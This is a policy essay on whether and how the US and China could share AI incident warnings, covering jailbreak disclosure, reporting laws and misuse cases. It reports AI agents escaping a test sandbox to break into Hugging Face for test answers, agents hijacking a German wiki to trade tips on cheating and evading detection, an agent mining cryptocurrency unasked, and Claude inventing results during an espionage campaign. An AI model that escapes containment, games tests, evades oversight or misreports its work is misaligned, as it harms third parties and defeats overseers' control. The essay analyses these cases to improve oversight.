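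A successful jailbreak is a harder thing to share than a software flaw, because the warning and the weapon can be the same few paragraphs of text. An intelligence service that received one could use it to get hacking help from a rival's model, and a criminal would need no technical skill to copy it. The parts of a warning differ a good deal in how dangerous they are:

| Part of the warning | Use to a defender | Use to a misuser |
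|---|---|---|
| The subject on which safeguards failed | Shows where to test | Little |
| Accounts and addresses behind the attempts | Can search its own users | Almost none, except to tell the culprits they have been noticed |
| A filter that recognises such requests | Can block them | Can test new wordings against it in private until one passes |
| The prompt | Can reproduce the failure and repair it | Complete, wherever the prompt still works |
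| The model's harmful answer | Little | Possibly greater than the prompt's |

A state can share the first two items with a rival immediately, but whether to share the prompt is a harder decision. It should almost never share the model's answer, because a developer can repair its safeguards without reading a recipe for a nerve agent.

The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards on its own servers, without users installing an update. An American laboratory could therefore fix its own model before sending a jailbreak prompt to a Chinese developer. If Chinese regulators treat a jailbreak as a product flaw, the Chinese developer would have to report it to the government within two days, but the prompt would no longer work on the laboratory's model. It might still work on other companies' models, because jailbreaks often transfer between models. The laboratory would have to test for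 that and warn those companies before telling anyone who must report to a government.

This sequence doesn't work for open-weight models, because a developer can fix the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded. A prompt that gets past the model's safeguards will keep working on those copies, so publishing the prompt is unsafe even after a fix. The sender could instead test the prompt on the Chinese developer's model, tell the developer privately which safeguard failed, and share the wording only if the developer can't find the problem itself.

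Withholding the prompt also stops making sense once misusers are trading it, because by then a hostile service can probably get it without the warning. The developer whose model is failing may be the only party without it.

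## Which AI incidents would a rival need to hear about, and who hears of them now?

A company that finds a jailbreak knows it has something to report, but a company whose own models cause an incident may not. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended.

### The Hugging Face break-in

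The victim was Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where developers around the world share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards and confined them to an environment that should have had no internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's answers, and broke in to look for them, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

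OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before that. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that AI agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, told the software's maker about a flaw the next day and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

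The models were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. The two companies then took another week to connect what each of them knew:

- On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion. The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out, that it didn't know which model was behind it, and that it had told law enforcement.
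- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems. Staff began shutting down the hacking test, but saw no link to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. It also said that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation.
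- On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison said his favourite detail was the call about the credentials. OpenAI was trying to help the victim when it learned that it was itself the attacker.

It is less clear what governments knew. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg, without giving dates, that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). The FBI declined to comment (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, learned of the attack from Hugging Face's website. Its 21 July notice, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent*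 (2026), relayed the company's announcement, which did not identify the model.

METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations, published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's August report. OpenAI had limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they had agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed its failures, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nearly everything outsiders know about the missed signs in May therefore comes from OpenAI.

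If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, its staff would have found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence but received no explanation from anyone in the United States for at least a week. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose. "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage," he wrote, and he expected an indictment or sanctions to follow.

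### How other cases came to light

ROME, an AI agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, had misbehaved in a milder way some months earlier. During training, it diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the activity, and the developers at first suspected an ordinary security problem. They described the episode in a passage of their technical report on the model, released at the end of December 2025, but the episode drew wide attention only in March 2026. It is unclear whether they told any authority.

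A Chinese team had published a warning about agents that exceed their task, months before OpenAI's agents started doing so, but the warning made no visible difference. OpenAI staff saw the behaviour in May, and the company later admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A general lesson is easy to share with a rival, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of their own alerts to take seriously.

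The clearest cross-border case involves DseWiki, a German site for programmers. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters on 4 September 2026 that OpenAI agents had taken over the site and used it to swap tips on cheating at tasks and avoiding detection. The activity began in May. When the site's moderator started deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups. In late August, two outside researchers searching the internet for signs of AI agents acting without permission found more than 15,000 edits. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, which made the source fairly easy to guess.

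Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. The company confirmed the incident the day after the story appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that the same researchers soon found traces of similar agents on more websites.

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July. Meta also disclosed that its models had got into outside systems. KQED pointed out in July that silence from the other developers, including the Chinese ones, does not mean they have had no incidents. They may have kept quiet about them, or may not have looked.

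These cases came to light through a victim, a research paper, two volunteers with a search engine and a company checking its old logs, not through a government reporting rule.

### Which incidents deserve a warning?

Most AI incidents are of no urgent interest to a rival government. A warning is worth sending if the harm can cross a border, the recipient would struggle to identify the source by itself, and waiting would make things worse. The table applies those tests to some typical incidents.

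| Incident | Can harm cross a border? | Can the victim identify the source? | Is delay costly? | Warn the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent is loose in other people's systems | Yes | Sometimes, but may take it for a state attack | Yes, within hours | Yes, at once |
| Someone is using a model to prepare an attack on the rival's power grid, or a biological weapon | Yes | Rarely, since only the model's developer sees the account | Yes | Yes |
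| Someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model | Yes | Not until the thief uses them | Yes | Yes, unless the rival is the suspect |
| Safeguards fail on an open-weight model | Yes | Usually | Somewhat | Tell the developer first |
| An agent misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, like ROME | No | Only the developer can | No | No, publish the lesson |
| A chatbot gives bad medical advice, or hiring software discriminates | Rarely | Usually | Not for the rival | No |

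The loose agent is the strongest case because the sender knows the attack is an accident and has the means to stop it, and the victim badly needs both. That knowledge loses value quickly. A message to Hugging Face on 11 July could have limited the damage, but by 14 July it could only have explained what had happened. Between rival states, though, an explanation may matter more than the damage.

Deciding whether to tell a rival about stolen model weights is harder, because the rival may be the thief. If a criminal gang took them, the rival is a potential victim and could help find the gang. A government that can't tell who took the weights will probably say nothing, and I think most governments would be right to wait until the weights turned up somewhere.

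ROME belongs near the bottom of the table because its developers caught it and Alibaba bore the costs. But it can be hard to tell at the time whether an agent is contained. OpenAI believed on 5 July that it had dealt with its problem, but the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. A developer that can't rule out an escape should treat the incident as an escape until it can.

### Who must be told today

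In December 2026 the developer of a powerful model may owe reports to several authorities, each with its own threshold.

| Rule | In force | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
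| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Since August 2025 | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The governor's Office of Emergency Services |
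| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China's cyber incident reporting measures | Since November 2025 | Cyber incidents above a set size, such as losses of more than 5 million yuan or a leak of over a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for other operators | Sector regulators and police, or the cyberspace authorities |
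| China's national emergency plan | Since February 2025 | Names AI safety among the risks to prepare for, without a threshold of its own | None specific to AI | Local governments and ministries, up to the State Council |

California's rule did not require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. An official of the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explained why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories require actual injury or worse. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,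 or $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than a break-in with no injuries and modest losses.

Arnold and Llerena objected that the law requires a report only once the developer knows how dangerous an incident was, even though the report would help others judge the danger. The emergency office responded in a statement to Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair point about ordinary hacking, but it doesn't explain why the law should exclude an AI system that escapes a test and attacks a third party.

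New York's 72-hour deadline, shorter than California's 15 days, would not have helped. The RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident, so an incident exempt from reporting in California is also exempt in New York. Reports will also contain little detail. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally.

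California may close the gap. OpenAI has asked the state to toughen its AI law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In November, the state's experts recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

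The European rules reach further on paper. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about the German wiki, but a spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The wiki's agents had caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied. Article 55 of the EU AI Act binds developers only once they have put a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The code of practice covers a model's whole life, including development, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal, but developers choose whether to sign it.

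China's deadlines are by far the shortest. Its measures don't mention AI specifically, but they cover cyber incidents whatever the cause, so if an AI agent crippled a Chinese hospital's computers, the incident would have to be reported within hours. The reporting threshold depends on damage, however, and an agent that wasted some of its owner's computing power, as ROME did, would almost certainly fall below it. Separate rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to report illegal content and illegal use, but these rules don't cover a model still in the laboratory. The emergency plan shows that Beijing regards AI accidents as something a government should prepare for, alongside epidemics and earthquakes, but it doesn't specify what such an accident would look like.

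### A common form and the public databases

Reports written for such different rules are hard to compare. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, tried to fix this in February 2025 with a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It lists 29 items under eight headings, which include the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the model and its task. The framework is voluntary, and those who use it have to fill in only seven of the items.

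The framework would give two governments a shared vocabulary, and China could adopt it without joining the OECD. But it doesn't specify when to report or to whom, and it suits incidents that somebody already understands. Hugging Face, for example, could not have filled in the model's name when it made its announcement on 16 July.

The public databases collect incidents that are already in the news. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found only two organisations that tried to collect AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database held 547 incidents in September 2023, and AIAAIC, a similar repository, had more than 1,100 entries. Members of the public submit media reports to both, and the two classify harm differently, so their figures can't simply be combined. AIAAIC excluded artificial general intelligence and geopolitical issues, roughly the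 subjects that would most interest a rival state.

The OECD also runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories, with a notice that the entries are not its official view. The German wiki incident began in May 2026, but the monitor has at least two entries that misdate it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) to spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classes that break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, while California's emergency office thought it too minor to report.

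Despite their faults, these databases are open to readers in Beijing and Moscow, unlike any government reporting system. A rival can use them to learn what kinds of accidents happen, but not to find out about one that is under way.

### Nobody has to tell a rival

None of the rules in the table requires anyone to warn another government, but some allow it. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena would like the United States and its close allies to use that provision. A regulator would find it much harder to sign such an agreement with a country it suspects of stealing secrets from the companies whose information would be shared.

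A duty to warn would not have been enough in July. If Washington and Beijing had had a staffed incident channel on 11 July, and the agents had been inside a Chinese company, the American officer would have had nothing to send because OpenAI didn't know about the break-in. From Hugging Face's report to law enforcement, made no later than 16 July, the officer could have learned that an AI agent was attacking companies, but not whose it was. That information was available on 20 July at the earliest, nine days after the break-in began. In the German wiki case, the wait would have been months.

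The response failed at several points before any government was involved. One team noticed traces the agents had left but didn't report them up the chain. On-call staff let a test continue. Four people told Reuters that later efforts inside OpenAI to investigate more widely met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers discouraged investigation.

Lower thresholds would get more information to governments, but they could also give companies a reason not to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena noted that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company is better off skipping it. They suggested a minimal notice during an incident and a full report afterwards, with anonymous or combined reports where possible. A laboratory would be even more reluctant if it expected its report to reach Beijing,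 so a government that wanted candid reports would have to promise to remove anything about the model before passing on a warning.

OpenAI has said it will write rules on which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a test and who tells the outsiders affected. A warning to a rival government would have to start with the same rules. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the staff on call had an alert and could have stopped the test.

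## What do AI companies know about misuse, and can it cross the divide?

OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its own agents had done. A company that runs a model can discover a person misusing it much sooner, because that person has to type the plan into the company's computers.

### What a provider sees

The victim of a computer break-in can see what the intruder did on its machines, and police may later seize a server. If the intruder used an AI model, the provider (the company that runs the model for customers) has the instructions the intruder gave the model, sometimes from before the first attack. The provider also has the email address, payment card and network address behind the account.

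In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. They counted roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

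The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and write an attack for it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step.

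A victim's logs would have recorded the attack, but not the pause for approval, the other targets, or the signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. Anthropic could see all of this. But it couldn't see anything the group did without Claude, and it couldn't assume the transcripts were accurate, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A warning based only on the transcripts could have alerted organisations to break-ins that never happened.

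Account records also may not show who is using an AI service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI services, and used one victim's account for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Other customers come through resellers, which open accounts in bulk with false names and stolen cards, and sell access in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. One account that appeared to have a single user belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

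Providers also learn about activity unrelated to attacks. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in what it called adversarial states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have been used for weapons as well as medicine. In one case, a scientist deliberately kept the names of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in progress reports written with Claude's help. Anthropic argued that providers now have a view of such threats that governments lack, which is probably true. But the scientists' own governments could equally describe the search as an American company reading their researchers' drafts.

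### What companies publish and what they hold back

OpenAI and Microsoft began this kind of reporting in February 2024, when they closed accounts they linked to Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers. OpenAI has published more cases since, and Google publishes a tracker of threats involving AI.

Anyone can read these reports, including officials in Beijing and Moscow, so they work as a crude warning system. But the GTG-1002 report contained no network addresses, no victims' names and no explanation of why Anthropic blamed China, so outsiders couldn't check the attribution. Anthropic said it had told authorities, industry partners and affected organisations where appropriate, but other organisations had nothing to search their systems for. Network addresses might have helped them. File fingerprints wouldn't have helped much, because the group mostly used free tools that honest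 security testers also use.

Anthropic published more in September 2026. One case concerned a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised its service as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic published the studio's domains, a server address and the apps' technical names, which the public could search for. It also gave Apple and Google the details of how the apps got past their reviews, and told the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, so each company learned about the part of the problem that only it could fix.

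Published indicators go out of date quickly when attackers also use AI. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets were consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. In a case like that, the list of targets is more useful than the list of malware files. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

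### Sharing inside the United States

The dating studio used models from several companies. Claude ran the conversations, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and an image model made the profile pictures. Each provider saw only one part of the operation, which looked harmless.

This is the practical reason for the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. In the dating case, Anthropic contacted the other companies itself and didn't say whether the Forum was involved. Its sharing with the US government is also hard to measure. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but it hasn't published how often it does so or what criteria it uses.

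No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum. If a gang used Claude for half of an operation and a Chinese model for the rest, each company would hold only part of the evidence, and neither would have an agreed way to ask for the other's.

### The Moonshot and DeepSeek cases

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. It is a standard technique, and Anthropic uses it on its own models. American companies object when a competitor does it to their models secretly and on a large scale. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of this. It counted about 190 million exchanges with Claude, more than 151 million of them by Alibaba.

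Two of the seven, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had gone further. Both publish their models' weights but also run chatbots and other services. According to Anthropic, both passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training.

Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one period of ten days. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek picked out people who were using its models through certain outside programming tools and forwarded the requests of some of them. These customers had sent material that they would never have knowingly given to an American company:

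- A Kimi user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army uploaded surveillance records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside army facilities.
- An engineer building a system for a large state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and live credentials, meaning passwords or keys that still worked, from several major Chinese companies.
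- An employee of a Chinese technology company had DeepSeek analyse documents that set out the full specifications and goals of a flagship AI programme.
- Engineers working for a city police force used DeepSeek to build a tool that compares people's movements with police records.
- An IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry exposed live credentials for a Russian government database.

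Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company had commented publicly by 22 September. The only detailed account therefore comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which has not published the logs behind it. Anthropic also said it didn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

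### Who could have warned the people affected?

| Who | What they knew | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and DeepSeek | Whose requests they had forwarded | A warning would have admitted the forwarding |
| The resellers | That the traffic passed through their accounts | Their business depends on staying hidden |
| Anthropic | What the requests contained, passwords included | It had no relationship with these users |
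| The US government | Whatever Anthropic chose to tell it | Its spies might want the passwords |
| Chinese and Russian response teams | Probably nothing before the report | Nobody is known to have told them |

The two Chinese companies were by far the best placed to write to the customers, since they had the customers' contact details and could have done it in an afternoon, but they also had the most to lose by doing so.

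Anthropic could have written to CNCERT/CC, or to the Chinese companies whose passwords it had seen, but its report doesn't mention doing so. A short private notice that certain passwords had been exposed would have revealed little about how Anthropic catches distillers. The Russian database is a harder case, because helping an agency tied to the Russian defence ministry secure its systems might have breached American sanctions and would have been politically unthinkable during the war in Ukraine.

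The public report ended up being the warning. A Russian official who read it would have learned that a defence-related agency had leaked credentials through DeepSeek, but not which agency or which database. The Russian business daily Ведомости reported the forwarding claims the same day in *Anthropic обвинила китайских ИИ-ботов в перенаправлении запросов в Claude* (2026). If the credentials passed through DeepSeek during the 14 days in July for which Anthropic counted its traffic, they had been exposed for at least 41 days by then.

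The delay mattered because outsiders other than Anthropic may have seen the data. Anthropic found that resellers often save the exchanges they relay and sell them to laboratories, and that SenseTime, another of the seven companies, had bought such transcripts from data vendors, so the engineer's passwords could be in a collection that nobody has examined yet.

### Beijing's two answers

Chinese officials have consistently rejected the distillation charge. On 22 July 2026 the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China opposed politicising technology and trade (北京青年报, *白宫官员指责月之暗面复制Anthropic模型 外交部回应*, 2026). Outside researchers complained that the Americans had shown no evidence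 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). The evidence Anthropic published in September supports a charge against Moonshot, but not quite the one Kratsios made. Anthropic said that most of the requests Moonshot forwarded had gone to its Opus models, and it described Zhipu as the company that had targeted Fable.

US law enforcement and intelligence agencies named six Chinese companies on 8 September. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and asked Washington to refrain from unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or in law, according to *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网).

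China responded differently to the forwarding. Within two weeks of Anthropic's report, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned all seven companies and was concentrating on DeepSeek and Moonshot, as The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to find out how serious the leak was. They worried that military, police and company data had reached the Americans, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western reports. Stan noted that Alibaba, responsible for most of the copying, was not the focus. If regulators had cared mainly about distillation, they would have started with Alibaba.

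Beijing acted on the information that affected China's security but rejected the accusation that suited the commercial interests of the American company that had published both. At the time of Stan's article, the regulator had not decided on any penalty.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Kimi case had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology", according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Bessent was promoting his own talks with Beijing at the time, and the case shows little about how powerful Kimi is, since the trouble arose when Moonshot sent requests to a different model. But it does show Beijing how much an American provider can learn by accident about China's army and police, which may be a better reason to want a channel than the one Bessent gave.

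### Why sharing with China is harder

Anthropic competes with the people its warnings accuse and lobbies against them. Two days after the September report, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). A Chinese commentary, 钛媒体's *Anthropic之恶*, argued that the company's "AI safety" looks more and more like a business.

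Anthropic replies, in effect, that distillation is also a safety problem. Its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly mention the subject, and the safeguards do not transfer with the abilities. This is a reasonable argument, although the copying company can add its own safeguards. It would be easier for a Chinese reader to accept if it were not in the same document as a warning about leaked passwords. A provider could send the leak notice separately and weeks earlier, through a response team with no stake in the market.

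Customer privacy is a second obstacle, because nearly everything a provider knows about misuse comes from reading what customers wrote. Giving that to a foreign government is a serious step even when the customer is a criminal, and the two governments disagree about who is a criminal. Brown noted that China's spy chief had warned of AI being used for "cognitive" warfare against the government, which might include a person using a chatbot to write leaflets against the Communist Party. Anthropic lists surveillance systems for monitoring dissidents among the misuse it has stopped. If an agreement to share information about "misuse" didn't define the term, it could oblige an American company to report the leaflet writer to China, and a Chinese company to tell the United States about police using AI to monitor dissidents.

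The reader of a useful warning also learns something about how the provider caught the misuse. When Anthropic shut one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba's operators quickly moved to a second, which might have lasted longer had they known which signals gave away the first. This risk calls for more caution with Chinese developers than with American ones, because several of the Chinese developers are among those the methods are meant to catch. But it is a weak reason to withhold a victim's name or a stolen password, since neither reveals much about the method.

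Anthropic's ban on users in China, Russia and Iran creates a further difficulty, because those users still get in but hide who or where they are. Anthropic may see that a user is in trouble but have no address to write to. The user has little reason to come forward, since that would mean admitting to a fake account. Chinese companies are better placed to reach foreign users because they do serve them. Xiaomi's models had hundreds of users writing in at least a dozen languages, many of whom came through services popular in the United States and Europe. Chinese providers therefore hold records that Western police might want, so Washington has something to ask for in return.

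### Models without a log

Every report described so far depends on a company that runs the model, so no such report could cover an open-weight model run on a private machine. If the user rents computers from a hosting company, that company may see some of the activity, depending on the service. Otherwise the first evidence is whatever reaches the victim.

Running a downloaded model gives honest users more privacy. The engineer who leaked passwords through Moonshot's service would have leaked nothing by running a downloaded copy of Kimi. Criminals get the same privacy, and a provider that bans someone may push them towards a model that no provider logs. Anthropic found that some users had backup models ready for when Claude refused, and noted that anyone can now download ready-made systems for running automated attacks.

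Bessent told Axios that Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful, without guardrails", and that anyone in the world could import them. He also thought that Beijing hadn't realised how powerful they were. "Without guardrails" is too sweeping, because Chinese developers do train their models to refuse some requests, but users can remove that training from a model they have downloaded. American companies publish open-weight models too, and they also can't monitor how people use the downloaded copies.

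For open-weight models, governments and companies would have to share a different kind of information. They can exchange test results, such as how much a particular model helps with an attack, and tell each other when traces on a victim's side suggest that an attacker used an open-weight model. Sharing test results doesn't require accusing anyone, but the developer of a strong open-weight model may take a bad result as another commercial attack.

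### Can a provider tell a gang from a government?

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Chinese experts have proposed misuse by non-state groups as common ground. Bessent said his talks with Beijing had covered non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. The proposal is attractive because, as with Conficker and spam, neither government would have a reason to protect the culprits. But somebody has to decide which groups are non-state, and at first that will often be the AI provider.

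An attacker's skill used to help identify them, because running many break-ins at once took a trained team. Anthropic now says that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In its recent cases, a lone activist, several criminals and a state's spies each ran campaigns against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. This weakens part of Anthropic's reasoning from November 2025, when it stressed how well-resourced and professional GTG-1002 was and called it a Chinese state-sponsored group. In September 2026 it referred to the same campaign as "suspected" state-sponsored. Anthropic may have had better evidence that it didn't publish, but a Chinese reader could fairly point out the change.

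What the attackers do with their access is a better clue, and providers can often see it:

| Case | What Anthropic saw | Its judgement | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 targets in industry and government, hand-offs to other teams | Chinese state-sponsored | Anthropic published no evidence that ties it to China |
| The Russian-speaking operator | Ukrainian officials' messages, drone makers' designs | Consistent with Russian state espionage | A contractor or a patriotic volunteer could choose the same targets |
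| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Ransom demands, a shop for stolen payment cards | Criminals after money | Some hackers work for a state and steal on the side |
| A grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox | Plans for work at a state-associated laboratory, written through a reseller's account | State-associated research with possible weapons uses | It may be ordinary medical science |

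A provider can identify people seeking money with reasonable confidence, because they eventually ask for payment. It is much worse at telling a government's own officers from contractors and sympathisers. Biological cases are the hardest, since a state laboratory and a terrorist's front might both present their work as medicine. The two governments therefore have a clearer basis for cooperating on fraud and extortion than on the biological attacks that worry them most.

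Mistaken warnings would do less harm than they seem to if the company bans the accounts before it sends the warnings. Suppose an American company sends Beijing 50 warnings a year about groups it believes to be criminal, but one in ten of those groups works for the Chinese state. Five of the warnings would then reveal to some part of that state that the company had spotted its operation, but the operators would already know this from the bans. The only new information would be what the company put in the warning, so it should include the targets and the stolen data and leave out how the company linked the accounts.

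Calling a group criminal when it might not be can help, as it did when China blamed criminals for the theft of American personnel records. A provider that writes "we have stopped a group attacking these hospitals" leaves the recipient free to arrest the group or, if the group works for the recipient, to call it off without admitting anything. The recipient could also use the notice to warn its own hackers. That risk is usually worth taking when a hospital is still under attack, but if the sender's government is quietly watching an intelligence operation, it would probably tell the company to stay silent.

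## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents, and what is still undecided?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel. If a company found a gang using its model against a hospital in the other country, the channel could give it someone there to notify. Each government has published one sentence about the channel, and the two sentences use different names for the technology.

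### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department, which led the American side, saw the talks as specialised work on risk. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

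Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official AI dialogue then lapsed for more than two years.

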